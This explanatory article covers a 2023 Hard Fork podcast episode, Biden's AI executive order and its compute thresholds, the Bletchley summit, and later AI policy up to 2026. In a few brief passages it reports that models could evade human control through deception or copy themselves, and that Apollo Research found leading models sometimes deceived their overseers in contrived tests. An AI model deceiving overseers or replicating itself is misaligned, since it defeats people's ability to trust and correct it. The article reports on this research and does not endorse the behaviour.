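# Hard Fork on Biden's AI executive order and the Bletchley summit (November 2023)

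## The episode and the executive order it reported on

*Hard Fork* was a weekly technology podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton hosted for The New York Times from October 2022 to August 2026. Its episode of November 3, 2023, "Casey Goes to the White House + The Copyright Battle Over Artificial Intelligence + HatGPT", came out four days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI with Newton in the audience. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government, which a later president can revoke. Biden's order, number 14110, covered subjects from bioweapons to tenant screening and was meant to make developers of the largest AI models report to the government on what they were building.

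Roose was a technology columnist at the Times. Newton, a former reporter at The Verge, had founded Platformer, a newsletter about the tech industry, in 2020. Roose recalls in *Leaving The Times* that they launched the show weeks before Elon Musk bought Twitter and OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that they later decided to cover AI almost exclusively. Roush (2026) reported in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* on June 18, 2026, that Roose had announced he would leave the paper in August and start a company with Newton. NPR distributes their new show, "Machine Gods", which is also about AI, according to Flynn and Fischer (2026) in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*.

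The 2023 episode runs for about 65 minutes. Its show notes, Hard Fork's *Casey Goes to the White House* (2023), briefly describe three segments. In the first, Newton reports from the signing. In the second, Rebecca Tushnet, a professor at Harvard Law School, explains why artists suing the makers of AI image generators may struggle to prove infringement. The third is HatGPT, the hosts' recurring round-up of the week's tech headlines. The notes also link to Newton's newsletter about his trip, Roose's breakdown of the order, and a report on a ruling in the artists' suit. Neither Newton's nor Roose's article is a transcript of what they said on air.

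The week went as follows:

- **Monday, October 30.** Biden signs the order in the East Room of the White House. On the same day a federal judge dismisses most of the artists' claims.
- **Tuesday, October 31.** Vice President Kamala Harris leaves for Britain.
- **Wednesday and Thursday, November 1–2.** Governments and AI companies meet at Bletchley Park in England for the AI Safety Summit.
- **Friday, November 3.** The episode comes out.

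Newton thought the White House had picked the date with the summit in mind. In Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, published between the signing and the summit, he wrote that US officials wanted to be seen as leading on AI safety while US companies led on AI itself. Harris more or less confirmed this at the ceremony, where she said the administration intended its domestic actions as a model for other countries, according to the White House's official transcript, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023).

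### What the order required

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages, mostly instructions to federal agencies with deadlines. The new duties for AI developers are in section 4.2.

A president needs a statute to impose duties on private firms, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defense. In his remarks, he compared using the act with mobilizing the country for war and developing COVID vaccines. Section 4.2 of the order required the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting duties on companies within 90 days, by January 28, 2024, so companies had no duties under that section on the day Biden signed the order.

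The duties applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), were trained on broad data, and could be used in a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such a risk: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model with such dangerous abilities met the definition even if it had safeguards to prevent their use.

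It is hard to know whether a model has such abilities before anyone has tested it, and harder still before anyone has trained it. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, is much easier to estimate in advance. Section 4.2(b) therefore left it to the Secretary of Commerce to work out proper technical conditions, and set three numerical thresholds for the meantime:

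| What the threshold covered | Level above which reporting applied |
| --- | --- |
| Any model | 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data center, with fast links between its machines | a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

The first figure is easier to picture with a common rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the word fragments a model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for every token. About two occur when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust that parameter.

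Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is some 16 times below the threshold. To cross it without adding parameters, the developer would need nearly 240 trillion tokens. Now take a model with 2 trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^12) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The executive order's main reporting rule was aimed at models that did not exist yet. Newton wrote in Platformer that the rule's compute threshold was higher than the compute used for the leading models of the day, including OpenAI's GPT-4, but should cover the next generation from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

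The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialized model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. But a model could cross this threshold without having the "tens of billions of parameters" in the definition. For example, training a model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens of genetic data would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is above the threshold. Section 4.2(b) applies to "any model" above the threshold, which suggests that compute was meant to determine whether a model was covered, but the drafting leaves some doubt.

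A computing cluster exactly at the threshold would need 10^6 seconds, or eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs get well below that speed, so a month or so is more realistic. The cluster rule therefore covered facilities that could produce a reportable model in weeks. It applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a facility, whether or not they trained models themselves.

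Model developers had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis. The first was their current and planned training activities, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the company guarded them. The third was the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harmful things, and whatever the company had done to improve safety. Owners of clusters had to report their existence, location and total computing power.

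Under a different emergency-powers law, Section 4.2 also directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who rented their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The interim test for such a model again used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

The rest of the order worked through agencies, and what it asked of them varied a good deal in force.

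The order gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on existing methods for labeling and detecting synthetic content, including watermarking, which embeds hard-to-remove information in AI output to show where it came from. The department then had another 180 days to write guidance, after which the White House budget office was to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the government's own content. These provisions did not require private companies to watermark anything, so they fell well short of Biden's statement at the signing that everyone has a right to know when audio or video is AI-generated.

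The biological provisions were stronger. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. The more practical measure was a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which the White House science office was to write so that suppliers would notice when a customer asked for a dangerous sequence. Suppliers could ignore the framework, but agencies that fund life-science research would have to require the researchers they fund to buy only from suppliers who follow it. This gave suppliers with many customers in publicly funded labs a strong incentive to comply.

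The order relied mostly on existing laws to address discrimination. The Attorney General was to coordinate their enforcement, call a meeting of the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days, and report within a year on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, parole and predictive policing. The Department of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring with AI, and the housing department had 180 days to publish guidance on tenant screening with AI. The order only "encouraged" independent regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to act.

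The order required a public consultation on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and a report to the president within 270 days. It set no special restrictions on these models.

### Newton's summary against section 4.2

Newton wrote in his newsletter, Platformer, that under the central rule, companies above the threshold "must perform safety tests on their models" and share the results before releasing the models to the public. Section 4.2 did require companies to share test results, but it didn't require them to run tests or set a deadline for sharing the results.

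The clearest evidence on testing is the interim rule, which applied until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, wrote its guidance on red-teaming. That guidance was due within 270 days, in late July 2024. Under the interim rule, companies had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not conducted such tests would have had no results to hand over.

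The rule for the period after the guidance is less clear. It covers a model's performance in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". The more natural reading is that the drafters assumed companies would test their models and required them to share the results. In the section that commissions the guidance, its stated purpose is to enable developers to run red-team tests, and it is listed alongside work on industry standards. This is normal wording for voluntary guidance. If the drafters had wanted a duty to test, they could easily have put one in section 4.2. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) also treat the provision as a reporting duty in *What’s in Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, a section-by-section summary for the legal site Lawfare. The rule could still be read as expecting every model above the threshold to go through such tests, and the Commerce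 Department might have written its rules that way.

Section 4.2 required companies to report "on an ongoing basis" and did not mention release. Because companies also had to report planned training, the government would usually have heard about a model long before the public did. But the section did not tie the test results to the launch date or give the Commerce Department the power to hold a model back.

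Newton made a related slip about biology when he wrote that the order forces makers of advanced models to screen them for their ability to help develop bioweapons. The order told government departments to evaluate that risk and to consult experts, including AI companies. The only screening required in its biological section was of synthetic DNA purchases, and only as a condition of research funding. Developers had to report any bioweapons tests they had run.

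A reporter in the East Room could easily have come away with the stronger version. Biden told the audience that the order would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, and that they would have to share "rigorous independent test results". Section 4.2 does not require proof or mention independent testers. The White House's fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described the duty more carefully, as notifying the government of training and sharing the results of all red-team tests. But it also said these measures would ensure that systems were safe "before companies make them public", which is probably where Newton's deadline came from. Bloomberg Law's *Biden Signs Sweeping Order Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published on the afternoon of the signing,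 also reported that the order required developers to safety-test new models.

The difference matters for judging how strict the order was. At least until NIST produced its guidance, a company could have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, run no red-team tests, filed its reports on the training run and the security of the weights, and released the model without breaking any rule in section 4.2. Later in the same newsletter, Newton says that the order creates more paperwork for developers but no real hurdles, which is closer to the text than his summary of the rule.

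## Newton's and Roose's verdict on the order, and the objections to it

In Platformer, Newton opens his account of the signing with Biden departing from his prepared remarks. Biden was supposed to say that a three-second recording of a person's voice was enough to fool their family, but he added that it could fool the person too. He said he had seen deepfakes of himself, AI-generated imitations of his face and voice, and that they sometimes fooled him: "When the hell did I say that?" The audience laughed, which Newton attributed partly to the unlikely image of an 80-year-old president browsing deepfakes of himself and partly to nerves.

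Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, talked to Newton about AI's benefits. He cited AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Researchers use it to discover drugs. He also hoped AI would improve local weather forecasts, reduce waste in the electricity grid and speed up the development of renewable energy.

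Newton asked Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office, whether the government had taken a side on open models. It had not. She called open source an engine of innovation, but said that any AI model is hard to make safe and that open release spreads the technology extremely widely. She said she would call the technology "democratizing" if she were still in venture capital and "proliferating" if she were still at the Defense Department, where she had led the research agency DARPA. Both words apply because a developer who lets anyone download a model can no longer choose who uses it.

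### Newton's two conclusions

Newton left Washington thinking that the government was regulating AI at the right time and largely on the industry's own terms.

Newton based his argument about timing on a comparison with social media. The US government paid almost no attention to the big platforms while they grew, so their harms caught it unprepared, and after eight years of debate it still had no law for them. This time, he wrote, officials had built up enough expertise to write a nuanced order while the technology was young. He gave some of the credit to executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had asked for regulation early and loudly.

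The design of the reporting rule strengthens his case. Its threshold was above the leading models of the day, so the government could set up the system before many reports came in. The rule would also waste fairly little effort if large models turned out to be harmless, since only a few rich companies would have filed unnecessary forms. If the models turned out to be dangerous, officials would already know who was training them and how well the companies guarded them.

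This is a good argument for starting to collect information in 2023. It is much less useful for deciding when to impose limits, and the order imposed almost none. Someone who expected dangerous models within a year or two could agree with Newton about the timing and still think the order far too weak.

On the industry's influence, Newton observed that the order built on voluntary commitments that 15 large tech companies had already made, and that it let them keep building more or less as before. Roose (2023) gives better evidence in his Times column on the order, *With Executive Order, White House Tries to Balance A.I.’s Potential and Peril*. Several AI executives told him on the day of the signing that they were relieved not to need a license to train large models. The order also didn't require companies to withdraw any product, reveal the size of their models or the methods behind them,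 or stop training on copyrighted work, and it promised them easier visas for skilled workers.

Newton thought this was "for better and for worse", and he seems right on both counts. Companies that accept a rule are less likely to fight it in court, and in 2023 they knew more about large models than anyone in government. But a rule they accept is likely to be weakest wherever their interests differ from the public's.

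### Roose's view

Roose was a little warmer. He saw the order as a middle path with "a little something in it for almost everyone", and the Hard Fork show notes describe it in nearly the same words. For safety advocates who feared human extinction, the order set reporting duties for the largest models. For activists and researchers who cared more about present harms, it gave agencies instructions on discrimination in housing, federal benefits and criminal justice. The companies got the freedoms listed above.

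He described the central rule more accurately than Newton did, since he didn't claim that it forced companies to test their models. But he too wrote that companies had to share test results before release.

Roose also worried about regulating too early, which Newton did not discuss. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, just before generative AI took off. Roose thought the new tools made much of the proposal obsolete, so lawmakers had to "shoehorn" them in. Biden's order was less likely to become obsolete because it mostly asked agencies for reports and guidance, and agencies could revise their guidance as the technology changed.

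The order's appeal to so many groups is better evidence about its politics than about its effects. Instructions to write guidance please people easily because nobody yet knows what the guidance will contain. Roose defended the order partly because he thought that, with Congress inactive, it offered the clearest guardrails the country was likely to get for the foreseeable future.

### The objections

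In Platformer, Newton quoted several critics of the order, including Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who complained in the newsletter AI Snake Oil of a "glaring absence of transparency requirements". They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose what data they use to train and fine-tune their models, who labels it, how they evaluate the models, and how people use them and with what effects.

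Newton agreed that the order did almost nothing to require new transparency, although earlier in the same newsletter he credited it with "baseline transparency". The two statements are compatible if the first refers to transparency to the public and the second to transparency to the government. The order required companies to report to the Commerce Department but not to disclose anything to outside researchers.

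This is defensible for some of the information. A detailed public account of how a model did on bioweapons tests could help people who want to make such weapons, and nobody should publish how a company protects its model's weights. But the critics had the better argument about labeling work and general descriptions of training data, which companies keep secret mostly for commercial reasons.

The dispute over open models was angrier. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning research division and taught at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review that some large tech companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open development. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, accused OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture,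 in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to govern. He wrote on X that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, disagreed on CNBC, saying that some regulation was already necessary because it would be a mistake to wait until something dangerous was imminent. His answer addressed the timing of regulation but not the charge about motives. Both men were defending policies that suited their employers, since DeepMind's owner Google sold closed models and Meta gave its models away. But their motives don't settle much here, because a company can profit from a fear that is also justified.

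The order put no special restrictions on open models, and its reporting duties fell on training runs that only very rich companies could afford, so a small open-source developer had nothing to file. The relief that Roose reported also counts somewhat against the capture theory, since an incumbent hoping to shut out competitors should want a licensing requirement. This evidence isn't decisive, because Roose didn't name the executives and Altman had himself proposed licensing to the Senate in May 2023. The accusation was mostly wrong about the order itself, but it was more plausible as a warning about later rules.

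Other critics thought the order was too burdensome. Roose expected AI's most enthusiastic supporters to resent any government limits, and their opposition became the Trump administration's official position. The cost of reporting is a weak objection, because a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations can afford to report on it. The precedent is a stronger objection. Biden had used a law written for national defense to regulate a commercial product, and once the government collects reports above a threshold, a later administration can lower the threshold or ask for more.

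Roose expected hard-line safety activists, on the opposite side, to want stricter limits on large models or a ban on releasing them openly. Biden's defenders could answer that he had gone about as far as he could without Congress. The Defense Production Act let him demand information, but a general licensing system would probably have needed a new law.

### The revocation and the 10^26 threshold

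Newton had warned that "the next president can simply reverse it". Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes in *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026). The order had lasted less than 15 months.

The Commerce Department began demanding information under the Defense Production Act in early 2024, and in September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Newton had ended his newsletter by suggesting that the order might make companies "feel the consequences" if they abused the administration's trust, which it could no longer do once revoked.

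Both hosts had also expected the next generation of models to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. No authoritative count of the models that have done so exists, because developers seldom publish their training compute and the reports that would have given officials a count stopped with the order. Hardware gives a rough idea. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of that speed reach the threshold in about 29 days. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a cluster of that size in late 2024. Outside estimates put its Grok 3 model, released in February 2025, at several times the threshold, and developers have built much larger clusters since.

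The prediction was right, but Grok 3 came out about a month after the order was revoked, and such models became common only later. While the order was in force, companies also had to report planned or ongoing training, so the government may have heard about some of these models then.

### Was the United States the most permissive market?

Newton expected the EU's AI Act to take effect in 2024, after which the United States might once again be developers' "most permissive market". The Act became law that year, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open models. These requirements are part of what Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani had found missing from Biden's order.

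The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's figure. Its developer must then evaluate it (including by adversarial testing), report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months.

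The hosts discussed Washington's likely change of direction on AI right after the 2024 election, in the episode *What Trump 2.0 Means for Tech*. The New York Times' show notes list the new administration's effect on the speed of AI progress among its subjects. The hosts returned to the change in July 2025, when Trump signed three orders on AI and the White House released an AI Action Plan. According to the show notes, they discussed how the government meant to target "political bias" in chatbots' output and "whether anyone will stand up against it", which suggests that they didn't much like the idea. In the same episode they asked researchers and writers to criticize their coverage, including whether they hyped AI too much or played down its harms.

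On December 11, 2025, Trump turned to the states. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so this one worked through pressure. The lawyers Forrest and Caravello, in *The White House’s Newest Executive Order on AI*, pick out its three main levers:

- a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court;
- a link between a state's AI rules and its eligibility for federal broadband money;
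- possible federal standards from the communications and trade regulators that would override state rules.

The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted, but states including New York and California kept passing laws about the most advanced models. *Trump Signs EO Targeting State AI Laws*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, discussed the December order, reports of Meta's income from scam advertising, and what can be learned from social media about the risks of leaving AI unregulated. In 2023, Newton thought the government had learned that lesson.

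His forecast looked safe until 2026, when the administration partly changed course. It had invited AI executives to a signing in late May but abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable changes, one of which shortened the government's early access to new models from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14.

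The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask the government whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, they could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they would choose with the government. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their ability in cyberattack and defense. The definition does not depend on training compute. The order also rules out using the framework to require a license or approval before release.

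The White House presented the framework to companies on August 4 but did not publish it. According to people familiar with it cited in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed a national security risk, but did not clearly define either condition. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

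| | Biden's order | EU AI Act | Trump's June 2026 order and framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding on developers? | Yes, for reporting | Yes, with fines | No |
| Main test for large models | 10^26 operations | Stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Classified test of cyber abilities |
| Safety testing | Developers share results | Developers must test models with systemic risk | Government may examine the model for up to 30 days |
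| Public information about training data | None required | Summary required | None required |

On the written rules, Newton was right. Europe has binding duties and the US federal government has a voluntary scheme.

But the US government also acted outside its written rules for AI. In June 2026 it put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nothing in Biden's order would have done that. The United States was still usually more permissive than Europe but less predictable, so a developer choosing between the two markets in 2026 had to weigh known duties in Europe against few duties and some chance of sudden intervention in the United States.

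This also complicated the free-market criticism of Biden's order. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favors light regulation, told Nolan that the administration seemed headed for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach, and called the new framework a "de facto licensing regime". "Licensing" is a strong word for a voluntary process, though after the Anthropic case a company might reasonably doubt how voluntary it was.

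The argument about regulatory capture also returned in a new form. Ng and LeCun had feared in 2023 that rules would crush open models, but in 2026 some developers of open models worried about being exempt, because customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others thought the exemption would help companies catch up with the leaders. The exemption also meant that the rules didn't cover the Chinese open models that worried Washington most. Later in August the White House reportedly planned to include open models once their cyber abilities matched those of Mythos, according to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*.

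Secrecy made the suspicion of capture worse. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies got, and that a coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published. LeCun's warning fits this episode better than it fitted Biden's order, which he was writing about, because anyone could at least read the rules in that order.

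Roose's pessimism about Congress has held up so far, though lawmakers have become more active. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators' draft would also override state laws but would go further on safety by giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' gains in the November midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe.

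## The Bletchley summit in the same week

The show notes for the November 3 episode don't mention the AI Safety Summit, which had ended the day before. The hosts may have discussed it on air, but the clearest record of either host's views that week is a short passage in Newton's newsletter, Platformer. Newton wrote that US officials wanted to be seen leading on AI safety while US companies led the industry. The passage was published before the summit opened, so he was explaining why the United States had acted when it did, not judging the summit. He also took Biden's remarks to imply that the country would, for once, compete with its allies in regulation as well as in innovation.

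The United States was competing that week with an ally, Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes in the Second World War. They were to agree on next steps for making "frontier AI" safe, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) names Harris and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, among the guests. Wikipedia's *AI Safety Summit 2023* also lists the Italian prime minister, the president of the European Commission, US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo and a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. Altman, Meta's Nick Clegg and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, attended from industry.

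### What the participants agreed

Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union had agreed to it, including the United States and China, as James and Suleiman (2023) reported for Reuters in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*.

The Bletchley Declaration described AI's benefits, then warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also listed bias, privacy, fairness and human rights among the issues governments needed to address.

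*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* asked rather little of anyone. The governments said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and "encouraged" them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous abilities. The governments promised to study the risks together, to write their own policies, which could differ from country to country, and to meet again in 2024.

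On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China is not on the list. Governments also hoped to invest in their own testing capacity, share results where relevant and eventually develop common standards.

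The UK government presented this as a move away from letting companies alone decide whether their models were safe. It was a change of principle, and it went further than Biden's order in that governments were meant to do some of the testing, whereas the order only made companies share their test results. But unlike the order, the Bletchley arrangement wasn't binding, so a company could refuse to share an unreleased model.

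Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to their next models before release. In August, the US institute signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By December, a year after the summit, the two institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, though this testing still depended on the companies' consent.

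The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an independent international "State of the Science" report on what frontier AI could do and how dangerous it was, according to a UK government statement. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, would lead it.

### Newton's account of US motives

Harris's schedule fits Newton's account well, because the US government could have saved some of her announcements for another week if it had been content to follow Britain's lead. On the summit's first day, while the delegates met at Bletchley, she gave a speech on AI at the US Embassy in London. She announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, which was already writing the order's guidance on red-teaming. Sunak had announced Britain's institute only six days earlier. Harris also presented draft rules for federal agencies' use of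 AI and $200 million in pledges from foundations.

Other journalists read the timing as Newton did. Emerson Collective's *Unpacking Biden's AI plan* (2023), a podcast episode released the same day as Hard Fork's, describes the order as "timed strategically" to coincide with Harris's trip. This is weak confirmation, since its makers probably also inferred this from the dates.

The list of companies in the testing arrangement supports the other half of Newton's account. Nine of the ten were American or American-owned, and the tenth was Mistral, from France. Any international deal on frontier models would therefore mostly affect US companies, which gave the US government a strong reason to shape it.

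The summit can explain the order's timing much better than it can explain why there was an order at all. The White House had said in July that it was drafting one, before Britain set the summit's dates. And a wish to be seen leading doesn't explain what Harris chose to say. She argued that "AI safety" had to include harms that were already happening, and gave the examples of an older man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the people concerned.

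The remark was fairly pointed, since she made it in London on the day her hosts were discussing catastrophic risk. It may have been another bid for leadership, this time over what "safety" meant. It also matched the order, which gave agencies a good deal of work on discrimination. So Newton was probably right about the timing, but his explanation leaves out a substantive disagreement that the administration was willing to air in public.

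### Two verdicts on the summit

The case for calling Bletchley a diplomatic success rests mainly on the United States, China and the EU all signing one text about the dangers of AI. Their agreement could not be taken for granted, because two weeks earlier the United States had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China, and Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, had urged him to withdraw China's invitation. The warning also got attention, and The New York Times put it in a headline, *Global Leaders Warn A.I. Could Cause ‘Catastrophic’ Harm* (2023).

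The declaration was a reasonable first step, but it would not have been enough on its own. Governments sign vague texts easily, and China did not join the testing arrangement, where cooperation would have been more concrete. Still, governments are unlikely to agree on how to respond to a danger unless they first agree that it exists.

People who worried about advanced AI were often more excited about the UK institute. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, collected reactions in *On the UK Summit*. One commenter was delighted that the institute planned to test whether models could copy themselves or deceive people, with help from specialist groups such as Apollo Research. The commenter also noted that a major government was now paying for tests of deception, although nobody had yet seen a model pretend to share its developers' goals.

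The summit's critics could have cited that last observation. On October 30, more than 100 organizations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Amnesty International, published an open letter to Sunak. They called the summit a missed opportunity, a closed event with an agenda dominated by remote existential risks and a guest list that favored a few big technology companies. They wrote that it gave little say to the people most affected by AI, who were already facing harms such as being fired by an algorithm or refused a loan because of their identity or postcode. Newton linked to a report on the letter in his newsletter but did not discuss it.

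The letter contains two complaints, about the agenda and about the guests, and they deserve different answers.

Defenders of the summit's guest list could point to the first day. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the discussion as "broad and inclusive", and its summaries of that day's roundtables mention participants from civil society and academia as well as governments and companies. That is a fair reply to the criticism that only executives and ministers attended. The defence is weaker for the second day, when the testing arrangement was the main business and all the listed participants were governments or companies. Sunak's on-stage interview of Elon Musk after the summit didn't help either. Musk owned one of those companies, and he told Sunak that a time would come when nobody needed a job, a prediction that a union leader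 who had failed to get an invitation might have wanted to question.

The summit's defenders had a better case on the agenda. Most national governments already had laws on discrimination, employment and privacy, however badly they enforced them, but almost none had anyone able to check whether a new model could help build a weapon. A two-day meeting can't cover everything, so it made sense to concentrate on a problem that crossed borders and that no one was handling. The summit also covered AI's effects on society, including elections, bias and jobs, in one of its four roundtables on risk.

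The two sets of concerns overlap more than the argument suggested. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, in its discussion of losing control of AI, notes that the delegates resolved to define "decisions that should not be handed to an AI system". Those could include firing a worker as well as launching a missile. The fear of deceptive models also looked less remote by December 2024, when Apollo Research reported that several leading models sometimes deceived their overseers in contrived tests when deception helped them reach a goal.

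The critics' complaint that the summit excluded unions has held up better than their complaint that it focused on speculative risks. The British government could have taken catastrophic risk seriously and still invited the unions.

### The later summits

The agreement between the United States and China did not last until the next meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, where the United States signed the ministers' statement and China attended but did not sign. The main progress there came from companies. Several had published safety policies at Britain's request before Bletchley. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

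The positions were reversed at the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. China and India were among about 60 countries that backed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused, according to Just Security's *Key Takeaways from the Paris AI Action Summit*. Britain's government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't address national security enough. US Vice President JD Vance objected more broadly, saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and criticizing Europe's rules as excessive.

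The introduction to Reason's podcast interview *Kelsey Piper* (2025) calls Harris's 2023 message "pretty much the exact opposite" of Vance's. That overstates the contrast a little, because Harris had also insisted that governments could protect the public without holding back innovation. Of the ambitions Newton described, Vance kept the one for US companies to lead and dropped the one to be seen leading on safety.

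By 2025, Roose clearly thought the summit series that began at Bletchley had lost some of its focus on safety. After attending the Paris summit, he wrote in his Times column *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025) that the organizers had sidelined people worried about catastrophe, and that most talks on AI takeover had ended up at unofficial side events. Hassabis was saying that human-level AI could arrive within five years, and Altman and Amodei expected it sooner, yet Roose heard little urgency from officials. He compared them to policymakers on horseback trying to fit seatbelts to a passing Lamborghini. The notes for Hard Fork's *A.I. Accelerates in Paris + Can A.I. Fix Your Love Life?* (2025) also mention a "conspicuous lack of action on the safety front".

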